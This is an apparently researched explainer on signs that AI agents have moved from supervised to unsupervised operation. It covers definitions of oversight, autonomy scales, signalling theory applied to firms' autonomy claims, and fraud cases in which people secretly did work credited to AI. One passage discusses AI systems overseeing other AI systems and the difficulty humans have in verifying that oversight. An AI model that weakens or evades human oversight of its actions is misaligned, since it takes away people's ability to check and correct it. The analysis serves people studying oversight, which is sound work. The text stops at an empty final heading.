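# Signs that AI agents are moving from supervised to unsupervised operation

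## What it means for an AI agent to run unsupervised

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. A tool is a function the model can call, for example to look up an order or pay out money. Agents write software, answer customers and handle routine office tasks, and most have worked under people who approve their actions, watch them or check the results. Sellers like to advertise agents as autonomous, but people may still be supervising them, and outsiders usually can't check.

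Calling an AI system an "agent" doesn't establish that it runs unsupervised. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no accepted definition, and the major developers emphasize different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which makes independence part of the definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) requires only an AI system with tools that let it act. Anthropic's definition is more useful when an agent's independence is in question, because it includes agents that wait for a person's approval at every step as well as those that never do.

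### Two agents and the people around them

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to deal with complaints. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent reads the message, finds the order, concludes that the shop owes $40 and calls the payment tool. If the shop is cautious, an employee now sees a permission prompt, which is a request to approve this one action before the agent carries it out. The employee clicks yes, and the agent sends the payment.

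The same shop has a second agent that changes code. When an engineer asks it to fix a fault in the checkout page, it edits files, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change. Someone must approve the change and merge it into the shop's code before it can reach the production system, the live system with real customers and records.

A person can therefore check the code agent's work at two points: at permission prompts while it works and at the pull request when it has finished. Operation is supervised if a person approves the agent's actions beforehand, watches them as they happen, or reviews each result before it takes effect. An engineer who switches off the prompts but still reads every pull request is therefore supervising the agent. The refund agent has no pull request, so if its prompt is removed and nobody is watching, it runs unsupervised, meaning that its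 actions take effect without a person approving, watching or reviewing each one.

The two agents also differ in what happens after a mistake. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats approval as the designer's choice and reversibility as a property of the action, determined by how the tool works and how hard a rollback is in practice. An engineer can usually revert a bad code change in minutes, although that won't repair any customer records the change has already corrupted. A shop that has paid the wrong customer has to ask for its money back.

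### The jobs inside "supervision"

An employee who supervises the refund agent may have up to five jobs: approving refunds before they go out, watching them as they happen, reviewing them afterwards, being able to stop the agent, and answering for the loss when it pays the wrong person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the means for people to monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. This definition covers all of these jobs except answering for the loss. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists auditability, interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles in its companion report on agents.

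A shop can easily remove one form of human oversight of an agent while keeping others. Suppose it drops the permission prompt for small refunds. Nobody approves those refunds any more, but an employee may still watch the live list of payments and may read through it the next morning. If the shop then stops staffing the desk at night, nobody watches after six o'clock, though the morning review continues. That review is real control, since it can uncover a pattern of errors and lead someone to tighten the rules. But the night-time refunds are unsupervised, because the money leaves hours before anyone reviews them. The shop still has an off switch, but it is of little use at three in the morning, when nobody is there to notice that the agent needs stopping.

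People can do more of one kind of supervision as they do less of another. In its data on Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic found that experienced users approved fewer actions in advance than beginners did but interrupted the agent more often. Someone who counted only approvals would conclude that these users had stopped supervising. The figures are the company's own, and an interruption doesn't prove steady attention, but the data are at least as consistent with users supervising differently as with users no longer supervising.

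Answering for the loss differs from the other jobs because it doesn't require anyone to look at anything. Somebody always bears the loss, even if only the customer, so the job can move to another party but doesn't disappear. A policy brief from interface, a European think tank, cites the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. A similar rule for agents could move the shop's losses to the agent's developer without changing who, if anyone, checks the refunds.

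*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI systems that write and test software, traces most disputes about "human oversight" to an ambiguity in the term. Some people mean that a person approves each action ("in the loop"). Others mean that a person sets limits in advance, can halt the agent while it runs, and audits a sample later ("on the loop"). Both groups can truthfully call their agents supervised, but under the stricter definition above, an on-the-loop agent is supervised only while someone is watching it.

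### Five roles for the person

The best-known scale for all this comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and they rank agents by the role left to the user. Their own example is an agent that researches a report. The roles carry over to refunds if "user" means the shop's employee. (By their definition the user is whoever makes the initial request, which would be the customer, and a customer who approves his own refund isn't supervising anything.)

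1. Operator: the employee handles the complaint and calls on the agent for pieces of it, such as finding the order. The agent may suggest a refund but pays nothing until the employee agrees.
2. Collaborator: the two share the queue. The agent takes the broken lamps, the employee takes the angry letters, and the employee can take over any of the agent's cases at any moment.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and runs the queue, and consults the employee on matters of judgement, such as whether a loyal customer deserves an exception. The employee can pause it and ask for changes, but may have no way to take a case over directly.
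4. Approver: the agent turns to the employee only when it is stuck, needs a password, or reaches an action on a list that requires sign-off, say any refund above $500.
5. Observer: the agent pays every refund it thinks is due. The employee can read the log and has an emergency off switch.

An AI agent can be supervised for some actions and unsupervised for others. If an employee approves only refunds above $500, the agent issues all other refunds unsupervised. If nearly all refunds are small, nearly all of the agent's actions are unsupervised, even though the shop can truthfully say that a human approves the consequential ones.

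The limit above which a person checks the agent's work needn't be arbitrary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends choosing autonomy for each class of task, at the level where expected harm and the cost of review balance. As a crude example with invented numbers, suppose a check costs $1 of an employee's time and catches every error, and the agent wrongly pays 2% of refunds. Checking a refund of size $S$ is then worthwhile when $0.02 \times S > 1$, so above $50. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the limit rises to $200. A shop that raised its limit for this reason would be withdrawing people because the agent had improved, but from outside it could look identical to a shop that withdrew them to look modern.

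### Capability, permission and practice

Feng and colleagues insist that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, since even a very able agent can be required to consult its user before every step. But their proposed test seems to blur this distinction. The tester first runs the agent without help, then adds help round by round until it passes. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed, and an agent that passes alone is level five. This measures the agent's capability, regardless of what its owner permits it to do alone.

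*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), uses two five-level scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what the organisation allows it to do. The permission levels have nicknames for the human's role, which run from "hands on" through "instructions on", "eyes on" and "mind on" to "mind off". An agent's capability level is the highest permission level it can be given. The organisation chooses that level or a lower one based on the possible damage, whether anyone can undo it, and who would be accountable.

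The company runs both of its example systems one level of autonomy below what they are capable of. One system finds gaps in drilling-sensor data, diagnoses the cause and starts a job to fill them. It could run the whole sequence alone, but the company keeps it at "eyes on", with a person approving the consequential steps, because a careless repair job can corrupt every system that later uses the data. The other helps engineers who review around 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out tasks but only advises, because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once it is down a well. This is a company's account of its own systems, so it shows that at least one large firm keeps systems below their capability, but not how common this is. "Eyes on" also allows some actions without explicit approval if they are reversible or have some other safeguard, so an outsider who knows only the label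 can't tell whether a person sees each action.

Permission, unlike capability, also depends on the setting. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, gives the example of a machine that is authorised to run by itself in a warehouse but not in a care home.

A third quantity is how much people let an agent do unsupervised in practice, which can be less than the agent could handle. Anthropic calls this gap a "deployment overhang" and supports it with a comparison. METR, an organisation that measures AI systems on long tasks, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas only about one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted longer than 42 minutes. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, as Anthropic points out, METR's figure is the time a human would need, while the Claude Code figure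 is the time the agent ran. An agent that does five hours of human work in 40 minutes would produce both figures with no overhang.

Actual supervision can also fall short of what the rules require. The permission prompt may appear for every refund while the employee clicks yes without reading. Mitchell and colleagues collect reports of this "approval fatigue", and of experienced developers who trust an agent's plan to match what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and doesn't establish how often this happens. Still, a complete log of approvals doesn't prove that anyone supervised the agent. If the employee was already approving refunds without reading, removing the prompt would change what the agent is permitted to do but barely change how it is supervised.

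### When a program takes the person's place

A shop that drops the permission prompt can replace it with an automated check, a program or second model that allows or blocks an agent's action instead of a person. A second model might compare each proposed refund with the order and the customer's history, and block the refund if the order number is wrong or the customer has reported three broken lamps in a month.

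People then no longer supervise each act, but they still have control, because a person wrote the rules and chose the limits, and the check can still refuse a payment. Zheng and colleagues describe this change, at their "mind on" level, as a move from supervision during the run to design beforehand. They say failures then come more often from badly specified goals and limits than from slips in execution. An employee who misreads one complaint loses $40, but a badly written rule can lose $40 on every complaint of that kind until somebody notices.

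*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises Singapore's framework for agentic AI as recommending automated real-time monitoring combined with human approval at defined checkpoints. Nothing technical stops a company from keeping the monitoring and dropping the checkpoints. The five roles wouldn't necessarily reflect this change, because Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system. A refund agent supervised by a second model could be classed as level four, "user as an approver", with no person involved in any refund. The supervising model would also need to be checked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, and warns that human operators may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

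So it seems right to class the refund agent with an automated check as unsupervised, but wrong to equate it with an agent that can pay refunds without any check. Counting permission prompts can't distinguish the two, since the count is zero for both.

### Signposts

A signpost is an observable event or threshold, named in advance, that would show a shift from supervised to unsupervised operation. The term comes from a strategic planning method that James Dewar and others developed at the research institute RAND for the US Army as the Cold War ended. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) has planners start from an existing plan, list the assumptions it rests on, and ask which could plausibly fail within the planning period. The planners then name signposts for each vulnerable assumption. The paper defines a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates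 the changing vulnerability of an assumption".

Dewar's 2002 book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives a simple example of a signpost. A plan for dinner on a restaurant patio assumes good weather, and a morning forecast of rain is the signpost. The 1993 report uses an example from Peter Schwartz's account of planning at the oil company Shell. Shell was considering an expensive gas platform on the assumption that prices would hold, but a thaw between the Soviet Union and the West could have let cheap Soviet gas into Europe. Shell's planners worked out which politicians and economists might lead such a thaw, including Mikhail Gorbachev, so they knew whose rise to watch for.

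The hardest part of the definition to satisfy is the word "clearly". Dewar and colleagues require the indication to be unambiguous and genuine, and they expect ambiguity to be the harder problem. In one future they imagined, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention wouldn't confirm that change, and neither would three out of four, so planners have to weigh the instances that support it against those that don't. As an example of an indication that may not be genuine, they mention a bank robber waving an unloaded gun. They prefer signposts that are difficult to misrepresent, and economists' work on costly signals makes that preference more precise.

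An AI agent runs unsupervised when no person approves, watches or reviews what it does. A press release about a "fully autonomous" refund agent is weak evidence of this, because a company could write the same release with an employee still behind the agent. A payment log that shows refunds going out with no employee's approval attached is stronger evidence, though someone could still have been watching the screen. The timing of a sign also matters, because some signs would appear before people stop supervising and others only afterwards.

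The possible signs are products that stop asking for permission by default; people interrupting or correcting agents less often; write access to production systems, which lets agents change them as well as read them; contracts under which customers pay only when the agent achieves a defined result; insurance policies that exclude agents' actions or expressly cover them; laws and licences that require a human or waive that requirement; and the loss of jobs held by people who used to review the work.

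## Theory: what makes a sign of autonomy hard to fake

A shop knows whether an employee still checks the refunds its agent issues, but its customers and investors don't. Economists model this as a signalling game. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes a version in which a sender knows a fact about itself, called its type, and chooses a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the type, and decides what to do. Here the sender is a firm with an agent, its type is whether it has really removed human supervision, and the receiver may be a customer, an investor or a regulator.

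### When a signal separates honest firms from false ones

In the standard model, from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), an employer can't tell able job applicants from less able ones until some time after hiring them, but can see how much education they have. Spence asked when education would reveal anything about ability, even if it taught the applicants nothing useful.

In his example, a less able worker is worth 1 to the employer and an able worker is worth 2. An amount $y$ of education costs the less able worker $y$, counting effort as well as money, but the able worker only $y/2$. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ of education and 1 to everyone else. Able workers gain from reaching the threshold if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$, which means $y^* < 2$. Less able workers do better with no education if $1 > 2 - y^*$, which means $y^* > 1$. So at any threshold between 1 and 2, only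 the able workers get educated, which confirms the employer's belief that education is a sign of ability.

The same condition applies to firms. Let $G$ be what a firm gains if people believe it has withdrawn supervision, $c_H$ the cost of the signal to an honest firm and $c_F$ its cost to a false one. The signal separates them when

$$c_H < G < c_F,$$

so it must pay for the honest firm and lose money for the false one.

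An expensive signal can be uninformative. A $5 million launch event costs the same whether or not employees are helping the agent on stage. Spence showed that if education costs high- and low-ability workers the same, it can't reveal ability, yet everyone may still get it because employers assume that anyone without it has low ability. Sellers of agents could keep holding launch events for the same reason.

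### What a firm's own word is worth

A press release is the extreme case of a signal that everyone can send equally easily. Economists call such messages cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a sender's message can inform the receiver even when their interests differ, and that it can inform more when their interests are closer.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain this with an applicant called Sally, who knows her ability, and an employer who doesn't. In one version, Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and stressed in a job above it. She has no reason to lie, so the employer can believe her. In another version, the demanding job pays more and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would claim high ability either way, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

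A firm that wants investors to value it as an AI company has an incentive to say its agents run unsupervised, whether or not they do. The same firm has good reason to tell its own engineers accurately whether anyone will be watching the agent tonight, so a staffing rota is better evidence than a press release. A firm selling to hospitals may instead want its agents to look supervised whether or not they are, in which case its claims of careful human review deserve suspicion.

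Sobel and Crawford were mainly interested in the cases between these extremes. Suppose a firm wants buyers to overestimate the share of refunds its agent pays unsupervised, but only by 10 percentage points, because a buyer who overestimated it further would send work that the agent can't handle. Precise figures are then useless, because if buyers discount every claim, the firm will inflate its claims to compensate. But buyers can still learn something from vague statements. If they start out thinking every share equally likely, and the firm dislikes errors in either direction equally, it can truthfully say "mostly supervised" when the share is below 30% and "mostly unsupervised" when it is above. Buyers will take the first to mean 15% on average and the second to mean 65%. A firm at exactly 30% would like buyers to believe 40%, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching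 messages. Firms on either side of that cutoff prefer the true message. If the firm wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, no such cutoff would exist, and buyers would learn nothing from its statements.

Some market evidence suggests that cheap talk can convey information. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining interactions and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell. Any seller can type a round price, but it attracts lower offers, so it appeals mainly to sellers in a hurry. By the same logic, a firm's statement to investors that people still review a third of its agent's cases is informative, because it could lower the firm's valuation.

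*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, at one end of a continuum and verifiable claims, about which nobody can lie, at the other. Few real statements are pure cheap talk. A sentence on a marketing page comes close, but the same sentence in a filing with a securities regulator is further along the continuum because a false statement there could bring a lawsuit.

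### Warranties

A seller can also back its claims with money. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered products whose quality is hard for buyers to judge but whose failures are easy to see. For example, few clients can assess a lawyer's skill, but they can see whether the case was won, so a lawyer can offer to charge much less for a defeat.

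A warranty satisfies Spence's condition because it costs a seller more if its product fails more often. If the product works with probability $\pi$, sells for $p$ and comes with a payment of $w$ when it fails, the seller's average revenue is $p - (1-\pi)w$. Suppose two firms each charge a shop $3 to handle a refund request and pay the shop $200 whenever their agent gets one wrong. The firm whose agent errs in 0.5% of cases keeps an average of $2 per request, while the firm whose agent errs in 2% loses an average of $1.

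Grossman's own argument starts with a seller of boxed apples who may be vague but can't lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If there is no label, the buyer assumes that the box is empty. Grossman shows that similar reasoning applies to warranties. When buyers dislike risk, even a seller with no competitors has to offer a full warranty, because buyers treat anything less as a sign of poor quality. Since good and bad sellers both offer full cover, the warranty protects buyers but doesn't help them or outsiders tell good sellers from bad ones. In such a market, a vendor's refusal to cover its agent's mistakes would reveal more than another vendor's agreement to cover them.

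A warranty is evidence that a service makes few errors, but a firm can also keep errors low by having people secretly check the agent's work. Spence noted that a characteristic can signal one kind of ability and not another, because it may get easier to acquire as the first ability increases but not as the second does. A signal can reveal hidden employees only if using them makes the signal more expensive to produce. If checking a refund takes a minute and an agent pays 50,000 refunds a night, checking them all would take more than 800 hours of work, or over 100 people on eight-hour shifts, so a firm with a night staff of three can't be checking every refund. A price below the cost of a person's time is also evidence against hidden employees, unless the firm is willing to sell at a loss.

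### How far a sign should change one's mind

Most signs separate honest firms from false ones imperfectly. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a firm has withdrawn supervision ($W$) once an observer has seen a sign ($S$):

$$P(W \mid S) = \frac{P(W)\,P(S \mid W)}{P(W)\,P(S \mid W) + P(\text{not } W)\,P(S \mid \text{not } W)}$$

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 firms sell agents, of which 200 have withdrawn supervision and 800 haven't. An observer who knows nothing else about a firm should start with a 20% probability that it has withdrawn supervision.

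Suppose that 200 of 1,000 firms have withdrawn supervision from their AI agents. If 90% of those 200 put out a press release about their autonomous agent, and so do 60% of the other 800, there are 180 true releases and 480 false ones. A firm with a press release then has a 180 in 660 chance of being unsupervised, or about 27%. Now suppose that 30% of the unsupervised firms accept uncapped liability for what their agents do, compared with 2% of the others. That is 60 unsupervised firms and 16 supervised ones, so a firm that accepts uncapped liability has a 60 in 76 chance of being unsupervised, or about 79%.

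Even honest firms accept uncapped liability less often than they issue a press release, but accepting it is stronger evidence because the ratio of honest to false firms that do so is higher. An honest firm is 1.5 times as likely as a false one to issue the press release and 15 times as likely to accept the liability. In what Sobel calls a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different signal, which would move the observer's probability to 0% or 100%. In a pooling equilibrium, every type sends the same signal, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%.

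The 2% matters most and is the hardest number to estimate. If hidden reviewers kept errors low enough for 15% of the false firms to accept uncapped liability, the probability would be only 33%, not 79%. If the 2% is right but the observer starts at 5% instead of 20%, the probability would be 44%.

Repeating a weak sign doesn't make it strong. A firm willing to issue one false press release will probably issue nine more, so the later ones add almost no evidence. Treating all ten as independent would mean multiplying the odds by 1.5 ten times, which would wrongly raise the probability from 20% to about 94%.

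### Four questions to ask of a signpost

Nobody has measured these rates for agents, so an observer can only estimate them roughly. It helps to ask how much money or effort it would take to fake the sign, whether outsiders can check it, how easily the firm can reverse it, and whether its denominator is known.

The cost of faking a sign is what a firm that still has people checking its agent's work would spend to fake it, relative to what the firm would gain from being believed. A firm would spend almost nothing to stage a demonstration video in which a refund agent pays one customer while an employee approves the payment off camera. Staging payments to 50,000 customers overnight with three staff on duty would be much harder.

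If outsiders can't check a sign, they have only the firm's word that it exists. When a firm announces that it has accepted uncapped liability, for example, outsiders need to read the contract, because it may exclude the losses that matter. Grossman's argument that buyers can assume the worst of a vague seller also depends on claims that someone can verify after the sale. A claim that a payment left the account at 3:04 with no employee's approval attached could meet this standard, unlike a claim that the customer was happy.

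Reversibility matters because a firm can switch off permission prompts for a week, let a journalist watch, and then switch them back on. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between costs that a sender has accounted for from the start and "installment" costs, which it pays later, for example through continuing verification. A firm that spends heavily to rebuild its systems around an unsupervised agent has shown that it was serious at the time, but it can still bring back human supervision. If a firm instead pays an outside auditor every month to confirm that nobody approves the agent's refunds, it provides new evidence only for as long as the audits continue.

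A count of unsupervised actions is hard to interpret without its denominator, the total it comes from. "Our agent paid 40,000 refunds last month with no human involved" could describe 95% of a small shop's refunds or 2% of a large one's. If the firm knows the total and leaves it out, a reader who reasons like Grossman's apple buyer would assume the lowest plausible share. The choice of unit also matters. If people step in 50 times over 1,000 sessions of 40 actions each, they intervene in at most 5% of sessions and on average once in every 800 actions. Both figures are correct, but a firm that wants its agent to look autonomous will publish the second.

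### Where the theory can mislead

Spence's condition compares the cost of a signal with the gain from being believed, and for some firms the gain is enormous. If a firm that lied about its agent's autonomy expected to pay $20 million in claims but to add $500 million to its valuation, it would profit from accepting uncapped liability. Very poor firms can fake this signal too. A start-up with $2 million in the bank can accept uncapped liability, but its customers can't collect more than $2 million unless somebody else guarantees the payment. An insurer that has examined the agent before agreeing to pay would make the promise more credible.

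Overconfident firms are harder to detect than dishonest ones because they believe their own claims. Grossman assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, but a firm can be wrong about its agent. A firm that wrongly believes its agent errs in 0.5% of cases will sign the same contract as a firm that correctly believes this, so until claims arrive, the contract is evidence only of what the firm believes. In Spence's model, the employer eventually corrects such errors by seeing how the people he hired perform. An overconfident firm would eventually learn from its losses in the same way, but this may take years if the agent's mistakes are rare and large. Managers can also be wrong about supervision itself, such as when they think employees are reading refunds before approving them and the employees aren't.

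A sign can also lose its value because people are watching it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) raises the same problem for AI developers, asking how a signal can stop reflecting what it stands for once people know it is part of an incentive scheme. If investors began to reward low intervention rates, a firm could lower its rate without the agent needing any less help. It could split each task into more actions, make the stop button harder to find, or have employees correct refunds the next morning so that the corrections didn't count as interventions.

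Naming signposts in advance keeps planners from choosing whatever evidence suits them later, but it also tells firms what to imitate. One partial remedy is to watch several measures that are hard to improve together. A firm can easily lower its reported intervention rate, but unless the agent has improved, it will find it harder to also lower the hours its staff spend correcting refunds and the losses from wrong payments.

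The absence of a sign is usually weak evidence against autonomy. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's model to employers who differ in how well they can judge applicants directly. Some able workers then skip the signal, and better-informed employers hire them anyway. Similarly, a vendor whose customers can inspect its payment logs has little reason to offer them an expensive guarantee. In other cases no suitable signal exists. If education in Spence's example came only in amounts of one or three units, one unit wouldn't reliably deter the less able workers, and three wouldn't be worth it for the able ones.

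Regulation and caution can also hide a move to unsupervised operation. A law that requires a person to approve each payment gives a firm a reason to keep the permission prompt after employees have stopped reading it. A cautious legal department may refuse uncapped liability for any product, however good the agent is. In the illustrative population, 140 of the 200 unsupervised firms refuse it, as do 784 of the other 800. A refusal should therefore lower an observer's estimate of the probability that a firm is unsupervised only from 20% to about 15%.

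## Fraud cases: products whose autonomy was supplied by people

A firm can fake autonomy by hiring people to do the work and crediting it to software. This is one form of "AI washing", or making false or exaggerated claims about AI. The best-documented cases of hidden workers involve Nate, a shopping app, and Presto Automation's drive-through ordering system. According to US authorities, investors in both companies were told that automation rates were above 90% at times when people were handling virtually every order.

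### A shopping app with a call centre

Albert Saniger founded Nate, a shopping app, in 2018. A customer who liked a pair of trainers on a retailer's website could press one button in the app, and Nate would choose the size, fill in the card details and buy them. The company raised more than $42 million and told investors its assistant was "able to transact online without human intervention". The US securities regulator, the SEC (2025), alleges in a civil complaint that contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, placed virtually all the early orders by hand.

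Before investing $4 million in 2020, one fund asked Saniger how often a human had to get involved. He replied that the success rate was 93% to 97%, and above 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's customers. But he was describing "the automation piece only" and assumed a user base that "fairly represents the entire world", so these figures weren't a count of real orders. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a second round worth about $34 million, an employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Nate didn't automate a significant share of purchases until that autumn, using simple bots that worked on particular websites.

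The fund had also tested the app, and its employee's purchase appeared to go through. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that staff could rush any orders those people placed later. If so, an investor's own test purchase was weak evidence that the app worked on its own, because Nate knew who was testing it.

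The Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* alleges that Saniger also kept the automation rate from most of Nate's employees by restricting access to the dashboard that showed it and calling the data a "trade secret". In June 2022, the technology news site The Information published an article that cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. Nate then failed to raise its next funding round and closed in January 2023.

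Saniger has pleaded not guilty to securities fraud and wire fraud, and no court has yet tested the allegations. *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes his as the first about AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement. A status conference is set for 5 November 2026.

### A rate that counted only restaurant staff

Presto's system took orders at drive-through restaurants. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), a settled SEC order, describes the first version of the company's own technology. Software transcribed the customer's speech, a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and software then read the confirmation aloud. Every order needed a worker, and a more advanced version that Presto began to pilot in June 2023 still needed one for about 70% of orders.

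Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed in five registration statements that the product eliminated human order taking. It also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate exceeded 95%. But that rate covered only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order entered entirely by a worker abroad counted as a non-intervention. Presto later disclosed that, even by this definition, the average across restaurants using its own technology was 85%.

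In October 2022, a Presto executive warned colleagues against quoting an automation rate to customers because it "infers no supervision which isn't true". In January 2023, another objected that investors were hearing about 95% accuracy when the AI was "doing NONE of the work". An analyst who covered the stock thought the rates meant that no human of any kind had intervened, and learned otherwise only from a filing in November 2023.

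Presto corrected itself in stages after learning that the SEC was investigating. It first disclosed that off-site workers entered and corrected orders, and then that over 70% of orders needed their help. Finally, it disclosed that the 70% figure applied only to the few pilot sites, and that at most other locations workers helped with 100% of orders. A reader who stopped at the second disclosure would still have believed that the software handled almost a third of orders alone.

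Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC needed to show only negligence for the main violation, so the order doesn't establish that anyone intended to deceive. The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, notes that Presto paid no civil penalty, and the SEC had taken the company's finances into account. This weakens the idea that false statements in official filings are expensive, since they can cost a nearly insolvent company very little. Individuals may risk more. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising firm, pleaded guilty in a case about fabricated results for an AI product and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, according to Quinn Emanuel.

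Presto had also made claims about technology it didn't fully understand. Until September 2022, all its deployed units ran on another company's system. Presto's executives knew that people supported that system to some extent, but according to the SEC they didn't know in detail how much. A company that resells someone else's agent can therefore overstate the agent's autonomy without knowing how much people help it.

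### An agent that needed "zero management"

Air AI sold small businesses a telephone agent that would supposedly do "the entire job of a full time agent" and needed "zero management". The US Federal Trade Commission sued the company in August 2025. *Federal Trade Commission v. Air Ai Technologies, Inc* (2025) alleges that customers lost roughly $19 million on coaching, software and resale licences. Some allegedly never received the agent, and others found that it often couldn't place a call, book an appointment or take down an email address.

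The FTC's complaint focuses on software that failed or never arrived, not on hidden workers. Customers had to do the extra work of scripting answers to every question a caller might ask. One customer spent months building a test agent to describe house plans. The agent read aloud parts of the script that were meant to be private, hung up on people and invented answers.

A refund guarantee shows a seller's confidence in a product only if the seller expects to honour it, and customers had no way to make Air AI do so. Its contracts promised refunds to customers who didn't earn back a multiple of their payment within months, and some promised refunds for any reason. According to the FTC, the company rarely paid. In August 2024 one of the owners told customers that the company had run out of cash, but it kept selling licences. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks to Ban Air AI From Marketing Business Opportunities*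 reported a proposed settlement in March 2026, subject to a court's approval. The operators would have to stop selling business opportunities, and the FTC would collect $50,000 of an $18 million judgment and suspend the rest.

### Fallback, labelling and two disputed cases

An AI product can rely on people without being deceptive. Presto later introduced a version called "Pure AI", which, according to Verdict Foodservice, attempts each order alone and passes it to a restaurant employee when it can't finish. This fallback is disclosed, much like the use of remote assistants to help robotaxis in difficult situations. Other companies pay people to label recordings that developers use to train the next version of a model.

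One way to tell these roles apart is to ask what would happen if the people stopped working. If they only label data, today's orders would still go through, though the product might improve more slowly. If they are a fallback, the difficult orders would fail, whereas every order would have failed with Presto's original version.

A company can describe work that people do in place of its software as routine support. After the article about Nate appeared, Saniger allegedly claimed that the company used "humans-in-the-loop" only for payment risk, data labelling, training and a few "edge cases". These are all ordinary uses of staff. Only a count of the orders that people completed could have shown whether his description was true.

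There is a similar dispute over how much people did in Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, where customers take what they want and leave, and are billed using cameras and sensors. In 2024 The Information reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon disputed this, and said that its reviewers mainly labelled video to train the system and checked a small minority of visits where the software couldn't determine what the customer had bought. Without Amazon's records, outsiders can't tell which account is right. The reported figure also doesn't show whether people reviewed sales before customers were charged, which would make the system supervised, or only afterwards.

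Builder.ai, a London start-up that sold app development, probably did not use hundreds of engineers in India to pose as its AI assistant, Natasha, though many outlets reported this when the company went bankrupt in 2025. International Business Times' *AI Startup Backed by Microsoft Revealed to Be 700 Indian Employees* is typical. *The Pulse #137*, from the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, had repeated the claim but withdrew it after its author spoke to former engineers, who described a real code generator built on Anthropic's model Claude. Builder.ai separately sold access to a network of outside developers. A repost of the newsletter, The Pixel Pioneers' *The Pulse #137* (2025), puts their number at 500 to 1,000 and suggests this is the source of the "700".

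The correction is better evidence than the original story because it comes from people who worked there, though former employees may want to defend their own work. It doesn't establish how much of each customer's app was written by people. The share may have been large, with more than 500 apps under way and that many developers, but customers who knew they were buying developers' time weren't deceived about it.

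### What an outsider could have checked

The strongest evidence against Nate and Presto came from internal messages, which outsiders couldn't see. But some checks were possible earlier.

Saniger told one investor that Nate processed an average order in 10 seconds. The SEC alleges that manual processing took substantially longer, so a buyer who timed an order might have noticed, unless Nate recognised the buyer's email address. A better test would be to place a hundred orders at once in the middle of the night. Software would probably slow down a little, but a handful of people would fall far behind. The test would work less well on Presto's system, because a worker who only has to enter a short order from a screen can nearly keep up with the customer.

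Staff can be hard to count because a firm with only three people on its night shift may also have a call centre abroad. Prosecutors allege that Nate used hundreds of contractors. If 300 people each worked eight hours a day and took five minutes per purchase, they could complete 28,800 purchases a day. So an outsider would need to count contractors as well as employees, perhaps by looking for job adverts and former workers. An investor can ask for the contractors' invoices.

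Prices are even weaker evidence when labour is cheap. A worker who earns $6 an hour and spends two minutes on each order adds 20 cents to its cost, which a vendor could easily hide in its fee. The authorities didn't say that unit costs exposed Nate or Presto, but an investor who could compare contractor spending with the number of orders should have become suspicious.

The easiest check is to ask what a published rate counts. For Presto, the useful question was whose interventions the rate included. For Nate, it was how many of the last 1,000 real orders had gone through without manual handling. A founder can lie in answer to either question, but a precise false answer is easier to disprove later than a vague one. If the founder refuses to show the log, an investor can assume the rate is near zero.

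Former employees can help only if they were able to know how the product worked. Saniger allegedly told the engineers working on automation not to discuss their progress with the rest of the company, so a former Nate marketing manager might have sincerely vouched for the AI.

### How common is it?

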